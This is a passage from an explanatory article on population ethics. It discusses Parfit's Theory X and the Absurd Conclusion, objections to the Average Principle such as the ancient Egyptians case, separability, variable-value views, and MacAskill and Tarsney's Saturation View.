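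Meacham discusses a similar objection, that his theory would require us to let humanity die out. He replies that our intuitions about extinction also reflect other concerns, such as people's wishes and the value of the species' survival. He adds that, in realistic cases, a decision not to have children may leave people worse off than they could have been. This second reply does not help with Parfit's case, where we can stipulate that nobody else is affected.

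Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Parfit's last papers contain everything needed for Theory X. They combine the Simple View and the Imprecise Lexical View with the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, which comes from a paper published after his death. On this principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Being brought into existence with a good life counts as a benefit, so the principle can explain why the fourteen-year-old girl should wait, because the child she could have later would benefit more from being born. The Simple View avoids the Absurd Conclusion, and the Imprecise Lexical View blocks the Repugnant Conclusion and answers the argument about Raised A Plus.

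The combination does not settle some comparisons. If one outcome has a certain number of people at level 100 and another has twice as many at level 75, the larger population receives more benefit in total but less per person. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Parfit offered no argument for how to balance the two. They have a good case that the combination meets the four conditions as he listed them, but he also wanted Theory X to have acceptable implications in every case. Because the combination includes a lexical view, its defenders must still choose between a version of (A) and the claim that a fixed number of excellent lives can make up for any amount of suffering.

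## Unknown societies, ancient Egyptians and distant planets

The argument about Raised A Plus, which Parfit found hard to answer, grew out of a simpler case in *Reasons and Persons*. In A+, one group is as large and as well off as the population of A. A second group is worse off, but its members have lives worth living. Parfit asked whether the second group's existence makes A+ worse than A.

Parfit supposed that the two groups were unaware of each other and could not communicate. A+ might be the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and A the same world with the Americas uninhabited. He kept the groups apart to exclude social injustice. If one group knew that the other was worse off and could help, not helping might be unjust, and A+ might seem worse for that reason alone. With the groups apart, A+ is a case of mere addition, because the extra people have lives worth living and affect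 no one else, and their existence involves no social injustice. In the Absurd Conclusion, ignorance does not serve this purpose.

Someone might still object to the inequality in A+, even though nobody perceives it. Maximin seems to support this objection. On this principle, the best outcome is the one whose worst-off people are best off. Parfit replied that A does better under Maximin only because some people with lives worth living do not exist in it, which he thought was no reason to call A better.

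### Cases against the Average Principle

The Average Principle implies that A+ is worse than A. If A has ten billion people at level 100 and A+ adds ten billion at level 60, the average falls from 100 to 80. Parfit used several cases, some of which he owed to the philosopher Jefferson McMahan, to argue that lowering the average by mere addition cannot matter.

Parfit found it hard to believe, but not absurd, that Adam and Eve's two lives would be better than a vast number of slightly worse lives lived instead. But the Average Principle also implies that it would be worse if a billion billion slightly worse-off people lived in addition to Adam and Eve. Parfit called this implication absurd, since Adam and Eve would still exist and nobody would have lost anything.

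The same reasoning applies to the birth of any child. Suppose a couple expect their child to have a life at level 60. If everyone else who ever lives has an average of 59, the child raises the average. If archaeologists then discover that the ancient Egyptians lived much better than anyone had thought, and the average is really 61, the same birth lowers the average and so makes history worse. But, as Parfit put it, "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

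A defender of the principle could leave past people out of the average. But if the average covers only people who live after we act, we could improve the outcome by killing everyone except the best-off people now living. Including everyone alive now avoids that result, but this version still faces a case that Parfit called How Only France Survives. In one possible future, people in every nation have lives well worth living, and the French are the best off for many centuries because of factors like climate and culture. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can make only enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been, partly because they can no longer import new art, literature and technology.

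Suppose that in one future the French make up one per cent of humanity and are at level 100, while everyone else is at level 80. The average is 80.2. In a second future, only the French survive, at level 99, so the average is 99. The Average Principle favours the second future, although the French are worse off in it and billions of good lives are missing. The principle also makes the decision to have a child today depend on how well people will live in the distant future, because the better off they are, the more likely the child is to lower the average.

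Any version of the Average Principle must at least include people whose lives overlap, and Parfit's Hell Three case applies even to a version that includes no one else. In Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the rest are the sadistic tyrants who torment them. The tyrants truthfully promise that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less than their parents. If the average is -90 and the children would be at -89, each birth raises the average, so the principle implies that the victims ought to have children.

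Parfit called several of these results absurd, but they are separate from the Absurd Conclusion. They are objections to the Average Principle, which does not imply the Absurd Conclusion. They also do not depend on timing as the Absurd Conclusion does. The Egyptians would affect the average just as much if they were alive today on an undiscovered island.

Under Grill's proposal to average within each generation, the ancient Egyptians don't affect the value of a child's life that begins now, but the islanders still do. Tarsney and colleagues argue more generally that this proposal escapes only the literal version of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on people who seem to have nothing to do with it.

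### Separability

The property that the Average Principle lacks in these cases is separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it for any populations X, Y and Z, where X + Z is the population that combines X and Z:

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

Z is the background population, which exists whichever option we choose. If a theory is separable, we can compare X and Y without knowing anything about Z.

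The Total Principle is separable, because Z adds the same amount to both totals. Any other theory is also separable if it gives each life a value that depends only on how good that life is, and adds up these values. Critical-level views, for example, subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's well-being before adding, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its well-being is above c. Prioritarian views give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off in absolute terms.

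A limit on the value of quantity violates separability. Suppose that each good life counts 1, up to a total of 10 billion in any century, and each bad life counts -100. Settlers could found a community with a billion good lives and 1,000 bad ones. If nobody else lives in that century, the community is worth a billion minus 100,000, or 999,900,000. But if ten billion flourishing people already live on a continent that the settlers have not discovered, the limit has already been reached. The billion good lives then add nothing, and founding the community makes the outcome worse by 100,000.

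Contact between the two populations would change nothing, because all that matters is whether they live in the same century. The community would make the outcome worse by the same amount even if the settlers traded with the continent every day. If the people of the continent had lived a century earlier, the community would again be worth 999,900,000, even if the settlers had grown up reading their books.

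The value of quantity on Parfit's theory is therefore separable between centuries but not within them. This protects the theory from the objection about the ancient Egyptians but also leads to the Absurd Conclusion. Under a single limit for all of history, the number of ancient Egyptians would again affect the value of later lives. If enough people had already lived well by the time of the pharaohs, every good life since would have added nothing. Dropping the limit, as Parfit did, makes the value of quantity fully separable.

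### Variable-value views and large background populations

In the simpler version of Hurka's variable-value view, as Sider explains it, each level of average well-being has a curve showing how value rises with population size and then flattens out. To evaluate a world, we find the curve for its average and read off the value at its population. Adding a person with below-average well-being moves the world to a lower curve, which can reduce its value by more than the extra person adds. Hurka accepted that adding someone with a life worth living can therefore make the world worse.

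The philosopher James Hudson objected that whether it is right to create a hermit who never interacts with anyone would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hudson thought that every compromise between the Total and Average Principles would fail in this way. Sider constructed his theory, which gives shrinking weights to lower-ranked good lives, as a counterexample. He proved that, on this theory, adding a good life such as the hermit's always makes the outcome better, whoever else exists.

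But Sider's theory is not separable either, and he conceded that the Egyptians can affect what we ought to do in a case with two hermits. Suppose that each weight is the previous one divided by 1.01. One hermit is at level 10 and the other at level 5, and we can raise the first by 1 or the second by 2. If nobody else exists, helping the first adds 1 and helping the second adds about 1.98. Now add a hundred Egyptians at level 8. They push the second hermit from second place to 102nd, so helping that hermit adds only about 0.73. On this theory, we ought then to give the smaller benefit to the better-off hermit because of people who died thousands of years ago. Another reason Sider gave for not endorsing the theory was its extreme implications for how to distribute well-being.

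When the background population is very large, however, some theories that are not separable begin to behave as if they were. Suppose that the background contains N people with an average well-being of c, and we add n people with an average of x. The overall average changes by

n(x - c) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, dividing by N + n is almost the same as dividing by N, so ranking options by the overall average is almost the same as ranking them by n(x - c). This is the value that a critical-level view with critical level c gives to the new people. Tarsney and Thomas proved that whenever this critical-level view ranks one population above another, the Average Principle does too once the background is large enough. They proved the same for variable-value views like Hurka's, but there is no general formula for how large the background must be for these views.

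One of their examples starts with ten billion people at level 1. We could raise them all to level 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, the Average Principle favours the first option however many people we could create. But suppose that we could create a trillion people, and that ten billion others on a distant planet have lives at level 0. The first option now gives an average of 1 and the second about 1.48, so the Average Principle favours creating the trillion.

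Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals and perhaps aliens, may be large enough for their results to matter in practice. If so, even someone who accepts the Average Principle may have to give great weight to how many people will live in the future. But the results do not answer the objection about the Egyptians. The critical level is the average well-being of the background population, so how well the Egyptians lived still affects whether a new life makes the outcome better. A large background population only makes it less likely that one discovery about the Egyptians would change the answer.

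Parfit's limit also becomes separable in a crowded century. Once the limit is reached, each further good life adds nothing and each further bad life subtracts 100, no matter how many other people are alive. This is a problem because only the further bad lives then affect the total value.

A defender of a variable-value view could make the value of extra lives decline so slowly that they keep nearly all of it even in a very large population. Spears and Stefánsson, who found that two such views are close to the Total Principle, calculated how slow the decline would have to be. They asked readers to suppose that the future will contain an enormous number of people who live much better than anyone does today. They then assumed that adding one happy present-day professor to this history, without affecting anyone else, would not make it worse. Their argument requires only that readers would accept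 this judgement if the future were like that, not that it will be.

One of the two views multiplies average well-being by a function of population size, as Greaves's version does. Adding the professor lowers the average, so the extra person must add enough value to make up for the loss. The other view ranks everyone from the worst off upwards and gives each person slightly less weight than the one before. Adding the professor moves everyone who is better off into a position with less weight. On both views, adding the professor makes things no worse only if the value of extra lives declines very slowly.

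Spears and Stefánsson then compared ten billion excellent lives with a larger population whose lives are each one per cent as good. On the Total Principle, the larger population is better once it exceeds a trillion. On the two calibrated views, the thresholds are 1.30 trillion and 1.13 trillion, respectively.

This argument has less force against someone who, like Hurka, is willing to say that adding a below-average life can make things worse. Another response, which Spears and Stefánsson mention, is to limit how much one person's well-being can contribute to the value of an outcome. But some enormous gains to people who are already very well off would then have no moral value.

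### The Saturation View

In "The Saturation View", a draft Forethought published in April 2026, MacAskill and Tarsney accept that the value of a life can depend on other lives, but try to restrict which other lives can affect it. They start from the judgement that a world full of varied, excellent lives is better than an equally populous one containing only copies of the best of those lives. If variety has value in itself, separability must fail, because whether a new life adds variety depends on which lives already exist.

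The theory represents possible types of experience as a landscape in which similar types lie close together. A good experience adds positive intensity at its own location and, to a lesser extent, nearby. A bad experience adds negative intensity in the same way. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) - ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here s is a type of experience, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at s, and C(s) sets how much value is available there. The function φ turns intensity into value, starting at 0 and rising more and more slowly towards 1. The integrals add up the results over the whole landscape, with μ measuring the size of each region.

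Forethought's draft also gives a simplified version, in which the landscape is a grid of nine cells and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Three units of intensity in a single cell are worth 0.75, while one unit in each of three cells is worth 1.5. Each near-duplicate of an experience adds less value than the one before, but different kinds of good experience do not reduce one another's value.

If two populations affect entirely different parts of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The undiscovered continent would therefore make no difference to the value of the new community unless the two populations had similar experiences. Even then, it would make little difference unless the number of similar experiences was enormous, because MacAskill proposes that φ should be almost a straight line up to that point. For example, he thinks that if trillions of perfect copies of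 an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to prefer creating some new form of life.

Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's post about the Saturation View, objected that a deep and happy life could add almost no value if aliens too distant to observe had already had similar experiences. The value of our actions would then depend on facts we probably cannot know. Häberli also rejected the defence that such cases require enormous numbers, because the Repugnant Conclusion requires them too, and avoiding that conclusion is one of the main reasons for adopting the view.

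In a May 2026 follow-up to the Forethought draft, MacAskill defended the idea that other lives can matter by suggesting that we think of all beings as parts of one collective person. What has already happened in my life can affect the value of what happens to me next, and other people's lives could affect the value of mine in the same way. This gives a reason to care about repetition across lives, but it does not address Häberli's point about unknowable facts. I can usually remember whether I have had an experience before, but I cannot find out whether distant aliens have had it.

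The difficulty is worst if the universe is infinite and every type of experience occurs infinitely often. On the simplest version of the view, every part of the landscape would already have its maximum value, so nothing we did could make the world better. Forethought's draft acknowledges that we may well live in such a world. MacAskill leans towards a version on which another good life would still make the world better, but only by an infinitely small amount.

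The Saturation View by default limits the badness of suffering too. So when enough similar suffering already exists, adding a large amount more together with one barely good life can be better than doing nothing. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. The alternative is to count suffering without limit, but then a minuscule risk of a sufficiently vast amount of suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia.

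The formula in Forethought's draft does not refer to dates, so Parfit's one-century and many-century outcomes have the same value if they contain the same experiences. The Saturation View therefore avoids the Absurd Conclusion. This would be true even if suffering counted without limit.

"Another Absurd Conclusion" is harder to avoid. As groups of ten billion people accumulate, the value of their happiness approaches its limit long before the badness of their suffering does, because the groups contain much more happiness than suffering. Suppose the kinds of happiness in these groups can contribute at most 100 and the kinds of suffering at most 10. The total rises to nearly 100, then slowly sinks towards 90. Beyond a certain point, extra groups make the outcome worse, but it remains very good. If the suffering could contribute up to 200, however, the total would sink towards -100. MacAskill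 thinks it is natural to set a larger limit on badness than on goodness, which makes a negative total more likely. If suffering counted without limit, enough groups would always make the total negative.
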